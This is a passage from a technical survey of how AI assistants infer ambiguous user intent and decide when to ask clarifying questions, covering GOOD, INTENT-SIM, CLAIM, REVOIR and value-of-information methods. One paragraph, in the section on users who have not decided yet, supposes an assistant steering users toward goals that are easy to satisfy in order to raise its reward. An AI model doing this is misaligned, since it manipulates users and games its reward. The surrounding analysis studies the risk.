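Nobody can solve such a game exactly. Ma and colleagues approximate a solution with a method called GOOD (Goals from Open-ended Dialogue), but they do not claim that it finds the best one. GOOD has two main versions.

GOOD, the version in *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, uses the role-play likelihoods. Its list of goals starts with only an "unspecified goal", for which the model plays a person without being told what that person wants. After each message, GOOD scores every goal on the list. If the user says "I'd like something refreshing" and the only other goals are cocoa and noodles, the unspecified goal explains the message best, so GOOD asks a language model to propose new goals. It uses another prompt to remove irrelevant or unsafe goals, and also drops any goal that repeatedly scores lowest. It then scores the list again and acts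 on the few most likely goals.

Ma and colleagues tested the scoring separately, using multiple-choice questions with five options. A language model rephrased each option four times to produce 20 candidate goals, and GOOD had to match the original wording of the correct option to any of its four paraphrases. It succeeded 94.4% of the time with the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 and 88.3% with the 70-billion version, compared with 20% for guessing. Recognising a paraphrase is much easier than interpreting an ambiguous request, so these figures are weak evidence of how well GOOD would do at the harder task. But they suggest that a larger chat model isn't necessarily better at modelling the user.

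Role-play likelihoods need the probability of words that the model did not choose, so this version works only with open models such as Llama. The version in *Flexible Agent Alignment* needs only ordinary replies. Its candidates are lists of up to eight goals. A language model compares a random 30% of the possible pairs and judges which list in each pair better fits the conversation. The winning list gets two win points and the losing list gets two loss points. If the model judges both equally likely, each gets one win point, and if it judges both equally unlikely, each gets one loss point.

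GOOD turns the points into a Beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a success rate, with parameters α (win points plus one) and β (loss points plus one). The mean, α / (α + β), is the estimated win rate. The variance, αβ / ((α + β)² (α + β + 1)), shrinks as the comparisons accumulate. GOOD acts on a list only if its mean is at least 0.85 and its variance is at most 0.02. The other lists are possible topics for questions.

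| Comparisons won and lost | α | β | Mean | Variance | Good enough to act on? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 won, 0 lost | 5 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.020 | No |
| 3 won, 0 lost | 7 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.012 | Yes |
| 5 won, 1 lost | 11 | 3 | 0.79 | 0.011 | No |

The mean is a list's win rate against the other lists, not the probability that the user wants what is on it, so 0.88 is the wrong value for p in Horvitz's threshold rule. Adding a few absurd lists to the comparison would raise the mean. Comparing more pairs would shrink the variance even if the user had said nothing new, because every comparison uses the same conversation.

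Ma and colleagues tested GOOD on simulated users, which a language model played from written profiles. One user was a marketing manager with a nut allergy who loves lemon drizzle cake. In the grocery task, the agent filled a cart. In the household task, it did chores in the AI2-THOR simulator, such as making breakfast or tidying a desk. The comparison agent could read the whole conversation but kept no list of goals. Human raters scored the results out of 100%.

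| Agent | Grocery cart | Household actions |
|---|---|---|
| Whole conversation, no list of goals | 65.1% | 43.8% |
| GOOD, with a model simply picking the likeliest list | 76.8% | 61.9% |
| GOOD, with pairwise comparisons | 74.8% | 63.5% |

Keeping a list of goals clearly helped here, but the pairwise comparisons made no difference that the raters could reliably see. In the experiments with role-play likelihoods, replacing the likelihoods with a simple prompt made the results significantly worse, but removing the goals altogether didn't significantly lower the human ratings. The two sets of experiments used different models and user profiles, so they don't directly contradict each other. But together they leave it unclear whether the list, the probabilities or neither is responsible for good results.

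Some of GOOD's benefit may come from keeping the agent on task. In the household simulator, the agent without a list often got stuck repeating useless actions after a long conversation. When Ma and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1-mini with o4-mini, a reasoning model, GOOD's lead over that agent in a judge model's scores fell from 35 points to 25. GOOD is also slow. With GPT-4.1-mini, the version with pairwise comparisons took 13.9 minutes per household task, compared with 4.1 for the agent without a list.

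In the coding tests, agents wrote Python functions for ten simulated users and worked on five real problems from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Ma and colleagues report that GOOD again served users' preferences better, although it usually needed more rounds and cost more. Many of the users' profiles described the function in full, including the errors it should raise, so the agent had little to infer and mostly had to get the user to state the requirements.

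### Measuring ambiguity by sampling

An assistant that only needs to know whether a request is ambiguous doesn't have to keep a running list of the user's possible goals. It can generate several interpretations of the request, or several answers to it, and check how much they differ.

*Clarify When Necessary* (Zhang and Choi, 2025) presents INTENT-SIM, a method that samples possible interpretations of a user's request. A language model writes one clarifying question, then answers it ten times as if it were the user. A second model groups the answers that mean the same thing. The uncertainty score is the entropy of the groups, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of answers in group i.

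For example, a user wants a French translation of "There, on the trunk." Six simulated users mean the back of a car and four mean a large box, which gives an entropy of 0.97 bits. Another user asks how many Grammy Awards Whitney Houston has. Eight simulated users mean awards she won and two mean nominations, which gives 0.72 bits. The assistant therefore has more reason to ask a clarifying question about the translation.

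INTENT-SIM samples interpretations of the user's question and is meant to measure only uncertainty about what the user meant. Sampled answers can also differ because of gaps in the model's training. For example, a model might give ten different numbers of Grammys only because it hasn't learned the correct one.

Zhang and Choi tested how well INTENT-SIM identifies the requests where clarification would improve the result, in question answering, translation and judging whether one sentence follows from another. They measured this with AUROC, a ranking score on which random choice earns 0.5 and a perfect ranking earns 1. INTENT-SIM was the best method in four of six combinations of model and task, but its scores ranged only from 0.50 to 0.63. In its best case, clarifying the 30% of questions it ranked highest gave 49% of the gain from clarifying all of them, and sampling answers did just as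 well. The models were GPT-3 and Llama 2, so newer ones might do better, but these scores are too low to rely on for deciding when to interrupt someone.

*CLAIM* (Yang, Zhao and Dou, 2026) samples answers from five different language models, groups the answers by meaning, and marks the request as ambiguous if the entropy across the groups is at least 0.45. A four-to-one split has an entropy of 0.50 (using natural logarithms), so the request is marked as ambiguous even if only one answer differs in meaning from the rest.

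The models' answers can differ even when the request is clear enough, and they can agree even when it lacks something essential, perhaps because all the models make the same assumption. CLAIM therefore has another model read the request and judge whether anything important is missing. If this judgement conflicts with the entropy, a further model decides. To choose a question, CLAIM generates three, simulates an answer to each, and picks the one that most reduces disagreement among the five models.

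All of this happens in advance to label about 10,000 training examples for a single 8-billion-parameter model, which then makes the decision alone. The table shows, for three sets of test requests, how often models trained on different labels correctly judged whether a request needed clarification.

| Source of the training labels | ClariLM-test | IN3 | CLAMBER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement among answers only | 74.6% | 79.6% | 48.6% |
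| A model's judgement of the request only | 73.4% | 76.9% | 51.4% |
| Both | 79.6% | 85.2% | 62.0% |
| Both, plus reinforcement learning | 81.9% | 87.0% | 65.2% |

Entropy alone did badly on CLAMBER, the most varied of the three sets, and even the full method was wrong about a third of the time. Qwen3-14B, a larger model without this training, reached 62.3% on CLAMBER. CLAIM also handles only the first message of a conversation, so it has no belief to carry forward when the user replies.

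### When the user has not decided yet

All of these methods assume that the user already has preferences for the assistant to discover. Ma and colleagues question this, citing research in psychology which holds that people construct many of their preferences when asked about them, rather than recalling them. They also draw on an account of intentions as partial plans that people fill in as they go.

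If this is right, the user who asks for cake ingredients may have no preference about the frosting yet. A probability of 0.5 for lemon frosting would then be a forecast of what the user will decide, which the assistant can influence. The user might sincerely choose one flavour when asked "Lemon or chocolate?" and another when asked "What kind of frosting would you like?" Bayes' rule treats an answer as evidence about a preference the user already had, so it misses whatever part of the preference the question created.

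If the assistant's reward is the number of goals it satisfies, and its questions influence which goals the user forms, it can also cheat by steering the user towards goals that are easy to meet. Ma and colleagues leave to future work the case where an agent's questions or persuasion change the user's preferences.

The argument applies to some things a user wants more than others. Someone with a dairy allergy had it before the conversation began, and the user with the cluttered desktop never wanted to lose the invoices. The idea of a hidden intent works well for facts and firm limits like these, which are also where mistakes do the most damage. It works less well for taste and detail, where an assistant might do better to show the user a draft and let them react.

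GOOD's experiments don't test whether it can follow preferences while people are still forming them. Each simulated user had a fixed profile and instructions not to reveal it too quickly, so an agent did well by uncovering a complete, hidden intent. Open-Universe Assistance Games were meant to avoid assuming that users have such an intent.

### Where the probabilities go wrong

A probability estimated by sampling depends on settings that have nothing to do with the user. INTENT-SIM draws only ten answers. If 60% of users meant one thing and the model sampled meanings in the same proportion, eight or more of the ten answers would still give that meaning about one time in six. INTENT-SIM also samples at a temperature of 0.5, which makes a language model favour its most likely words. For a choice that depends on a single word, this turns a 60/40 split into 69/31. The resulting entropy can still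 rank requests from more to less ambiguous, but an assistant shouldn't treat the share of answers that give a meaning as the share of real users who intend it.

Likelihoods are sensitive to message length. Suppose the model makes each token 10% more probable under one goal than under another, for some reason unrelated to what the user wants, such as the tone of the role-play prompt. Over 5 tokens this multiplies the odds by only 1.6, but over 50 it multiplies them by 117. Averaging over the tokens would prevent this, but it would also make a long, detailed message count for no more than a short one.

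A typing error makes a message less probable under every goal. The effect cancels out if the error lowers each probability by the same factor, but otherwise it can weaken the evidence. For example, "sweet" may be ten times as probable from a user who wants cocoa as from one who doesn't, while "swet" is only twice as probable because it is rare in the model's training data.

Users also differ in how they talk. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) treats a person's habits of expression as a second hidden variable beside the intent. It argues that intent becomes harder to infer as a conversation goes on, since people save effort by using pronouns and fragments. A prompt to play "a person who wants cocoa" leaves out these habits, so the model may misjudge someone who never writes more than three words. The choice of language model matters too. CLIPS used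 older models without preference training because their probabilities were more spread out. A model tuned to produce one good reply presumably assigns most of its probability to a few phrasings and almost none to the many other things a real person might type.

The most serious problem arises when the user's true intent isn't on the list of candidates. Bayes' rule can't raise a probability from zero, and the probabilities must add up to 1, so the listed candidates share all the probability even when they are all wrong. If the user who asked for something sweet wants ice cream, which isn't on the list, the assistant in the first example still ends up 71% sure of cocoa. The same can happen in any system that weights a list of candidates, including REVOIR.

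GOOD's unspecified goal only partly solves this. It triggers new proposals when a message fits none of the candidates, as with "something refreshing". But "something sweet" fits a user who wants cocoa better than one with no particular goal, so it triggers no new proposals and ice cream stays off the list. The assistant therefore overlooks missing intents when they resemble a candidate already on the list, and it may not discover the mistake until the user sees the cocoa.

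## How much is a clarifying question worth?

Horvitz's rule treats all questions alike, but an assistant can estimate the value of information separately for each question it might ask. This value is how much better the outcome is expected to be if the assistant acts after getting an answer instead of acting now. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces the idea to papers by Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966.

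Let b be the assistant's belief and V(b) the expected reward of the best action under that belief. If the user gives answer y to question q, the belief becomes b_y. Asking and then acting earns V(b_y), averaged over the possible answers, minus the cost of the question. Acting now earns V(b). The difference, leaving out the cost, is the value of the question:

value of q = Σ P(y) × V(b_y) − V(b)

The assistant should therefore ask only if the best question's value exceeds its cost.

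### One question with two readings

Suppose a user asks who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*. Edmund Gwenn played him in the 1947 film and Richard Attenborough in the 1994 remake. The assistant assigns a probability of 0.7 to the user meaning the 1947 film and 0.3 to the remake. A right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0.

If the assistant guesses Gwenn, its expected reward is 0.7. If it first asks "The 1947 film or the remake?", it is sure to earn 1, so the question is worth 0.3. If we subtract 0.1 for the user's time and patience, asking still yields 0.9, so the assistant should ask.

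But a user who gets the wrong name can also reply "no, the newer one". If that correction also carries a penalty of 0.1, answering first earns 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.97. This beats asking because every user would have to answer a question, while only 30% have to make a correction. When either a question or a correction would reveal what the user meant, answering first is better if the chance of being wrong times the penalty for a correction is less than the penalty for a question. Here, asking is better only if the penalty for a correction is more than 0.33.

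Now suppose the user wants an agent to buy tickets to a screening. Two cinemas are showing the two versions, neither gives refunds, and buying the wrong tickets has a reward of −5. Buying on the best guess has an expected reward of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−5) = −0.8.

| Situation | Act on the best guess | Ask first |
|---|---|---|
| The answer is final | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| The user can correct a wrong answer for 0.1 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
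| A wrong action costs 5 and nobody can undo it | −0.80 | 0.90 |

The question about the tickets is worth 1.8 if the agent has to buy something, but only 1 if it can also buy nothing and get a reward of 0. The value of a question depends on what else the assistant could do. The assistant could answer the original request by naming both actors. If that answer is worth 0.95 under either reading, the question is worth only 0.05, and the assistant shouldn't ask.

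Users also make mistakes. If they pick the wrong film 20% of the time, the assistant names the right actor with probability 0.8, so the question is worth 0.1, barely enough to justify asking it. At 30% the question is worth nothing, because even the answer "the remake" leaves the two readings equally likely.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues restate a classic proof that a free question can't lower the expected reward, because the assistant can still do what it would have done without asking. The gain is zero if the assistant does the same thing after every answer. The proof assumes that the assistant's probabilities are right. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) applies the same definition to explanations and accordingly treats the reward of a perfectly rational agent as an upper limit on what anyone could achieve with the same information.

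A question can also be worth asking when the assistant already knows what the user wants. According to *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), an answer has positive value only if it changes the assistant's belief, what it has authority to do, or the value of its later actions. For example, an assistant may be certain that a user wants some old files gone and still need permission to delete them.

### Information gain as a rival

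Many systems choose their questions by expected information gain, the expected fall in uncertainty about the user's intent:

information gain of q = H(b) − Σ P(y) × H(b_y)

H is the entropy of the belief. For the Santa request, a 70/30 split between the two films has an entropy of 0.88 bits. Suppose the assistant also doesn't know whether the user is settling a bet or writing a quiz, and considers these equally likely. This adds 1 bit of uncertainty. Asking about the film would remove only 0.88 bits, so an assistant that maximises information gain will ask about the bet instead, even though the user's purpose doesn't affect which actor played Santa.

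Nguyen-Hien and colleagues show that information gain is a special case of the value of information, in which the reward is the logarithm of the probability that the assistant gives to the user's true intent. In effect, information gain rewards an assistant for being sure of what the user wants, even if it does nothing with that knowledge.

Information gain doesn't require anyone to put a number on outcomes, though, and it can be the better guide when the assistant will ask several questions in a row. *Active Preference Inference using Language Models and Probabilistic Reasoning* (Piriyakulkij, Kuleshov and Ellis, 2023) shows why with 150 simulated shopping tasks. In each, GPT-4 played a customer who wanted one of ten similar products, such as phone cases, and the assistant could ask only yes-or-no questions. The assistant drew up eight questions, predicted the answer to each for every product,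 and asked the one with the highest expected information gain. It did better after three questions than two assistants that used GPT-4 with ordinary prompts did after four.

With ten equally likely products, a random guess is right 10% of the time. A question that splits them five and five raises this to 20%, and so does a question about a feature that only one product has (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 1/9 = 0.2). The two questions therefore have the same value if the assistant looks only one question ahead. But three questions that each split the remaining products as evenly as possible raise its accuracy to 80%, while three that each single out one product raise it only to 40%. Information gain does distinguish the two kinds of question from the first one asked, at 1 bit for the even split and 0.47 bits for the single-product feature.

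*Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (2025) combines the two criteria in a game where a player can ask a question or shoot at a hidden target. The player chooses a question by information gain, then asks it only if the expected chance of a hit after the answer, multiplied by a discount between 0 and 1, is higher than the chance of a hit now. With a discount of 0.9, a question that raises the chance from 0.50 to 0.54 isn't worth asking.

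### Choosing questions by information gain

A programmer's request for a function could describe too many programs to list. *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues, 2025) therefore has a language model write a sample of possible solutions and several candidate questions. The system works out which answer each solution implies for each question. It asks the user the question that splits the solutions most evenly, adds the reply to the requirements, and repeats the process with solutions that meet them. The method assumes that language models are better at producing solutions than at judging which question would separate them.

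The first test of this method was an animal guessing game, with 20 sampled animals and five candidate questions per round. The method found the animal faster than asking the model for one good question or asking it to pick the best of five. A version that weighted the sampled animals by the model's probabilities did significantly worse than one that treated them as equally likely. This is further evidence that a model's probabilities are a poor guide to what a particular user has in mind.

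In the second test, the model wrote code for 48 problems, and its questions were test cases. It could ask the user to confirm the output for a given input, or ask what the output should be. Choosing questions by information gain produced more accurate programs after four questions, although the advantage shrank with more capable models. Asking for the output could reveal more than asking for confirmation, but it would also be more work for a person to answer. In this test, the researchers got the answers by running a correct program.

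Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, tested their method on people, with about 40 in each condition. Their system, OPEN, learns which news articles someone would like to read. GPT-4 first lists ten features that might matter, such as whether an article is about science, and ranks them by importance. OPEN then gives each feature an uncertain weight and compares pairs of imaginary articles with two features each. It chooses the pair whose answer should reveal the most about the weights, and GPT-4 turns that pair into a readable question with examples.

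People answered questions for five minutes and then chose one article from each of 15 pairs of real New York Times articles. OPEN predicted their choices better, and after fewer questions, than a method in which GPT-4 chose the comparisons itself. But much of the benefit came from the explicit weights. When GPT-4 predicted the choices from a transcript instead, OPEN's questions did worse than open-ended questions that GPT-4 had written without any calculation. The weights also predicted people's choices better than their own rankings of what mattered to them did. When people saw the lists of features without GPT-4's wording, the predictions became significantly worse, and one participant reported being "thoroughly confused".

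Information gain is still a common criterion. Yang and colleagues used it to choose questions for CLAIM's training examples. *Do Reasoning Models Ask Better Questions?* (2026) found that models with stronger reasoning ask more informative yes-or-no questions, especially early in a game, and suggests using information gain as a reward in training. That reward makes sense in a guessing game, where the whole task is to find the answer. But a model trained this way for general use might learn to ask users informative questions that don't affect how it should help them, such as questions about their bets.

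### Confidence thresholds and the stakes

An assistant that can choose the most informative question still needs a rule for when to stop asking. Kobalczyk and colleagues leave this unresolved, and OPEN stopped after five minutes. Usually, the assistant keeps asking until its confidence in its best answer reaches a threshold, such as 90%.

As in Horvitz's rule, the right confidence threshold for asking depends on the stakes. Suppose a right answer is worth r, a wrong one is worth nothing, and asking a question that settles the matter subtracts c from the payoff. If the assistant's confidence is p, the question raises the expected payoff by (1 − p) × r before subtracting c, so the assistant should ask whenever p is below 1 − c/r. If c is 0.05, the threshold is 0.95 for an answer worth 1 and 0.995 for an answer worth 10. Most questions settle only part of the matter, which lowers the threshold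 by an amount that depends on the question.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, replace the threshold with a direct calculation. For a medical diagnosis, it works like this:

1. A language model assigns a probability to each possible disease.
2. The agent calculates the expected reward of the best diagnosis it could give now. If it is 60% sure and a right diagnosis is worth 10, this is 6.
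3. The model proposes five yes-or-no questions.
4. For each question, the model predicts how a patient with each disease would answer. The agent adds each possible answer to the conversation, has the model estimate the probabilities again, and recalculates the best expected reward.
5. The agent averages these rewards over the answers, then subtracts the current reward and the cost of asking. If the best question still comes out above zero, the agent asks it and starts again. Otherwise, it gives its diagnosis.

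Other tasks also allow multiple-choice questions, but never open ones, because the agent has to be able to list every answer in advance.

Dong and colleagues tested this in four domains. In the first, the agent identified one of 100 animals, for a reward of 1. In the second, it diagnosed one of 15 diseases from real conversations between doctors and patients, for a reward of 10. In the third, it saw a traveller's five earlier choices of flight and had to predict the next. In the fourth, it shopped based on requests with details removed, such as "buy a t-shirt". They compared this agent with others that never asked, asked a fixed number of questions, decided for themselves when to stop asking, or used a confidence threshold.

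They report that the method matched or beat the best tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. The comparison is demanding because they tried several thresholds and numbers of questions for the alternatives, then picked the best for each condition afterwards. On flights, GPT-4.1's choices earned the same reward after an average of 1.5 questions as when it always asked four.

Two cases show how the stakes affect when to stop asking questions. In the animal game, the agent stopped after eight questions, when it was only 55% sure of the right answer, an alpaca. An agent with a 90% confidence threshold would have continued to question 17 and given the same answer. In the medical case, the threshold agent would have stopped after nine questions, 90% sure of irritable bowel syndrome, which was wrong. The first agent asked four more questions and settled on constipation.

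The overall results are less one-sided than the count of 18 suggests. The table shows Gemini 2.5 Flash's combined scores on the animal and medical tasks. Judging by the published figures, each score is the total for ten animal games and one diagnosis, minus the penalty for asking questions.

| Cost per question | Best tuned alternative | Value of information |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.30 | 8.64 |
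| 0.02 | 6.88 | 7.72 |
| 0.05 | 3.65 | 5.01 |
| 0.10 | 2.28 | 1.38 |
| 0.20 | 0.00 (never ask) | −0.96 |

Unless the loss at a cost of 0.20 was bad luck, the model overestimated how much its questions would help. An agent that asks only when the expected gain exceeds the cost can't do worse, on average, than one that never asks, provided its probabilities are right. Dong and colleagues did find that the models' probabilities were less reliable for diseases than for animals.

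The detailed results also include several narrow losses, so the count of 18 must treat small deficits as matches. For example, with GPT-4.1 and a cost of 0.01, always asking the maximum number of questions scored 14.40 on the same two tasks, while using the value of information scored 14.14.

The experiment also doesn't separate deciding when to stop asking from choosing what to ask. Gemini diagnosed 55% of patients correctly after about eight questions chosen by their value, but only 30% after ten questions of its own. Knowing when to stop can't explain that gap, because the less accurate agent asked more questions. The improvement must come from better questions or better use of the answers. The prompt that generated the medical questions also included an instruction to halve the set of diseases each time, so information gain still influenced which questions were asked.

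### REVOIR

Unlike Dong's agent, REVOIR, the algorithm by Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, can learn from a correction. It also handles open-ended questions and free-text answers.

REVOIR forms its belief by having a language model propose up to five interpretations of the request and score each from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation. It then divides each score by the total to get that interpretation's weight, so scores of 7 and 3 for the two Santa films become weights of 0.7 and 0.3.

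To value acting now, REVOIR drafts an answer, and the model grades the draft against each interpretation on a scale from 0 to 1. The weighted average of these grades, minus the cost of reading the answer, is the immediate reward. If the user can reply with a correction, REVOIR also simulates the correction that each hypothetical user would send, updates its belief and drafts a second answer:

value of acting = immediate reward + chance of a correction × (reward of the second answer − cost of the correction)

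For the Santa request this is 0.7 + 0.3 × (1 − 0.1), or 0.97 again.

To estimate the value of asking, REVOIR generates five candidate questions. For each question, it simulates a reply from every hypothetical user, updates the belief, and calculates the value of acting on the updated belief. It then subtracts a penalty for the user's effort in reading the question and writing the reply. If the best question still has a higher value than acting without asking, REVOIR asks it.

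REVOIR estimates the chance of a correction as 1 minus the largest weight, whatever the draft contains, so it can overestimate the value of acting. For example, an answer that names both actors might have an immediate reward of 0.95, and almost nobody would correct it. REVOIR would still add 0.3 × 0.9 for a correction, for a total of 1.22, which is more than any outcome is worth.

### REVOIR on ambiguous questions

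Nguyen-Hien and colleagues first tested REVOIR on CondAmbigQA, a set of 2,000 ambiguous questions, including the one about Santa. GPT-4o-mini played the user and also judged the answers. The table shows some results for the small model Llama-3.1-8B. Messages carry no penalty up to a word budget, which is 100 words for the assistant and 50 for the user at the small setting, and 400 and 200 at the large one.

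| Method | Questions, if the answer is final | Correctness | Questions, if the user can correct | Corrections | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVOIR, small budget | 1.9 | 0.537 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 0.564 |
| REVOIR, large budget | 5.6 | 0.553 | 2.6 | 1.3 | 0.562 |
| Information gain, small budget | 2.0 | 0.526 | 2.2 | 1.4 | 0.560 |
| Information gain, large budget | 9.1 | 0.536 | 8.5 | 1.7 | 0.556 |
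| Entropy threshold | 3.9 | 0.522 | 9.9 | 2.0 | 0.541 |
| Prompted model (ReAct) | 3.8 | 0.541 | 4.5 | 0.6 | 0.568 |
| Direct answer | 0 | 0.495 | 0 | 0 | 0.495 |

REVOIR asked about half as many questions when the user could correct it, as expected from the worked example. The prompted model and the threshold method asked more. At the small budget, REVOIR's questions and corrections together rose slightly, from 1.9 to 2.2, so corrections mostly replaced questions as interruptions. At the large budget, the total fell from 5.6 to 3.9.

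The rows for information gain give the cleanest comparison of the two criteria because they use the same algorithm with only the reward changed. Rewarding the value of information improved the answers slightly and took far fewer questions. When the user could correct mistakes, the information gain version did score slightly higher than REVOIR (0.577 against 0.569, each at its best setting), but it needed 6.9 questions and corrections per conversation instead of 3.6.

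The prompted model, which reasons briefly before each move and calculates nothing, gave answers about as good as REVOIR's at the small budget. It asked more questions but used about a quarter of the tokens, 2,600 per conversation compared with 10,600. REVOIR had a clearer lead in correctness on two larger models, Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-5.4-mini, where the prompted versions rarely asked questions.

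With some reasoning, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite did better by answering directly than with any interactive method tested on it, because its answers tended to cover several readings at once. When asked about Santa, it listed actors from four versions, including two made for television. The judge didn't penalise extra length, which favours such answers. But if a user can find the right name in a list of four more quickly than they can answer a question, listing all four is the better policy, and a value-of-information calculation should select it. REVOIR can do so only if its single draft happens to cover several readings.

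### REVOIR in the kitchen

The second test was ADAPT, a simulated kitchen where an agent makes breakfast for someone with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. The score is the share of those preferences that the finished breakfast satisfies. All the agents used Llama-3.1-70B, and the figures for the other agents come from the benchmark's creators. In the table, the two numbers in each range are for users whose profiles were available beforehand and for new users.

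| Agent | Preferences satisfied | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 28–29% | 0 |
| Prompted model (ReAct) | 36–37% | 2.3–2.4 |
| Fine-tuned to ask (Reflection-DPO) | 43–44% | 9.5–9.8 |
| Asks at every opportunity | 51–52% | about 22 |
| REVOIR, no example users | 50–52% | 2.0–2.2 |
| REVOIR, with example users | 56–59% | 2.0–2.1 |
| Knows the preferences | 66% | 0 |

REVOIR, with profiles of example users in its prompt, satisfied 56 to 59% of preferences and asked about a fifth as many questions as the fine-tuned agent, which satisfied about 44%. It did so even though it had to ask all its questions before it started cooking, while the other agents could also ask during cooking.

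The value of information doesn't explain most of this lead. REVOIR did best when it kept a separate probability for each preference, such as "likes oat milk". In another version, each hypothesis was a complete set of preferences. Without example users, that version satisfied only 33 to 36% of preferences, no more than the prompted model, although it used the same rule for asking and asked about as often. Two questions also can't have revealed more than 22 questions would, so REVOIR probably did better than the agent that always asked because it was better at guessing unmentioned preferences and using them in its plan.

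### What the calculation leaves out

Dong's method and REVOIR both assume that the assistant will act straight after the next answer, which can lead it to skip useful questions. Suppose the film tickets come in four equally likely kinds, because the user might want either version on either Friday or Saturday. The right ticket is worth 1, a wrong one is worth −5, and buying nothing is worth 0. After one answer, two kinds remain, and buying one of them has an expected reward of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2. The agent would still buy nothing, so it calculates that either question alone is worth 0. Yet asking both, with a penalty of 0.1 each, would earn 0.8. An agent can avoid this problem by combining the two questions ("Which version, and which evening?"), but longer chains of questions require it to look further ahead.

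REVOIR also can't freely mix questions with actions, so it couldn't make Alice's pie crust first and ask about the filling later. Neither method accounts for when a question interrupts the user.

Looking even one step ahead takes a lot of computation. With five interpretations and five candidate questions, REVOIR simulates 25 replies before each decision. Kobalczyk and colleagues treat the cost of this computation as negligible next to the user's time, and Piriyakulkij and colleagues expect it to fall. Both views are reasonable about money, but the user also has to wait, so an assistant that computes for a minute to avoid a five-second question saves no time.

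Someone also has to set the penalty for asking a question. Dong and colleagues' method needs this penalty and the rewards for right and wrong answers as inputs, although they describe it as parameter-free. In their experiments, the method was given the same values that were used to score it. In real use, nobody knows whether the penalty for asking a shopper about shirt sizes should be 1% of the shirt's value or 10%. Their penalty is also linear in the number of questions, so the tenth question adds no more than the first. REVOIR's word budgets are easier for a user to understand, but questions within the budget carry no penalty, and a user who dislikes short questions as much as long ones can't express that with a word limit. In the kitchen task, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues set the penalty at 0.0005 per question, a twentieth of a percentage point of satisfied preferences, which was so small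 that it barely discouraged questions.

An overconfident assistant will ask too little even if the penalty for asking is set correctly. If it gives the 1947 film a probability of 0.95 when only 70% of users mean that film, it will value the question at 0.05 and guess. Guessing then loses an average of 0.2 compared with asking. The calculation can't reveal this mistake because it uses the same faulty probabilities.

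Nearly all of these results involved simulated users. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR with a simulated user who brushed off 20% of its messages with replies such as "Just go with your best guess." REVOIR's model of the user didn't include this habit, but REVOIR still gave the largest number of correct answers when its first answer was final. Real users can also lose patience and leave without correcting a wrong answer. In the Santa example, if half of the users who get the wrong name do this, answering first earns 0.835 instead of 0.97, and asking becomes the better choice.

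*From Questions to Decisions* (2026) shows how to measure the worth of a question without relying on a language model to judge it. In its benchmark, Ask2Decide, each task is an optimisation problem with missing facts that the agent can learn only by asking a simulated operator. A solver calculates exactly how much each missing fact could change the best decision, and how good the agent's final plan is given all the facts. This works only for decisions that someone can write down as an optimisation problem, which rules out most of what people ask a chat assistant.

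## Why do preference-trained assistants ask so few questions?

Almost all of a question's value comes from what happens after the user answers it, but in preference training, raters usually judge replies before that point. They see two replies to the same message and pick the better one. If one is a question and the other looks like a finished answer, the answer has an obvious advantage.

### The term that a single rating leaves out

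Let h be the conversation so far and a the assistant's reply. Training on single-turn ratings looks for the reply with the highest

R(h, a)

while training on the whole conversation would look for the highest

R(h, a) + Σ P(y | h, a) × V(h, a, y)

R is the value of the reply itself, minus the effort of reading and answering it. The sum runs over the user's possible next messages y, and V is the expected reward from the rest of the conversation after each one. A question has a slightly negative R, and all of its benefit comes from the sum, which the single-turn objective leaves out.

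The rater usually isn't the user, either, and so has to guess what the user meant, just as the assistant does. In the Santa example, 70% of users mean the 1947 film, and a rater who also assumes that film will see nothing wrong with the answer "Edmund Gwenn".

| How the reply is scored | Ask "1947 or the remake?" | Answer "Edmund Gwenn" |
|---|---|---|
| On the reply alone, by a rater who assumes the 1947 film | −0.10 | 1.00 |
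| On the reply alone, averaged over what users mean | −0.10 | 0.70 |
| On the whole conversation, if the answer is final | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| On the whole conversation, if the user can correct it | 0.90 | 0.97 |

Raters who judge a single turn tend to prefer an answer to a clarifying question. This preference is wrong only if the answer is final. When mistakes are easy to correct, answering is still the better choice, even if raters prefer it for a bad reason. Asking few questions is therefore not proof of a fault. It does harm when a mistake is hard to undo.

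Training can also magnify a mild preference. Developers usually penalise a model for straying from its starting point, and under the standard penalty the best policy multiplies the odds of each reply by exp(r/β), where r is the learned score and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose raters prefer a direct answer over a clarifying question 80% of the time. In the usual model of pairwise choices, this means a score difference of ln 4, or about 1.39. With β at 0.5, training divides the odds of asking by 16, so a model that asked a question in response to about 10% of ambiguous requests before training does so for about 0.7% of them afterwards.

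All of this assumes that raters ignore what would happen next. A careful rater could imagine the rest of the conversation and score the question by where it leads, and R would then already include the missing term. Developers could also show raters whole conversations, since learning from preferences doesn't require rating single replies.

### The same conversation with a person and with a model

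In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) compared models with people in identical situations. They took 300 conversations between two people, in which one gave emotional support, taught English or asked for a donation to charity. At each of that person's turns, they gave a model the conversation so far and had it write the next message. GPT-4 labelled three kinds of "grounding act": clarifying questions, follow-up questions that ask for more information, and messages that only acknowledge what the other person said.

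GPT-3.5's messages were on average 77.5% less likely than people's to contain one of these acts. Clarifying questions made up 3.1% of human supporters' messages and none of GPT-3.5's in that role. For teachers, the figures were 3.8% for people and 0.6% for GPT-3.5.

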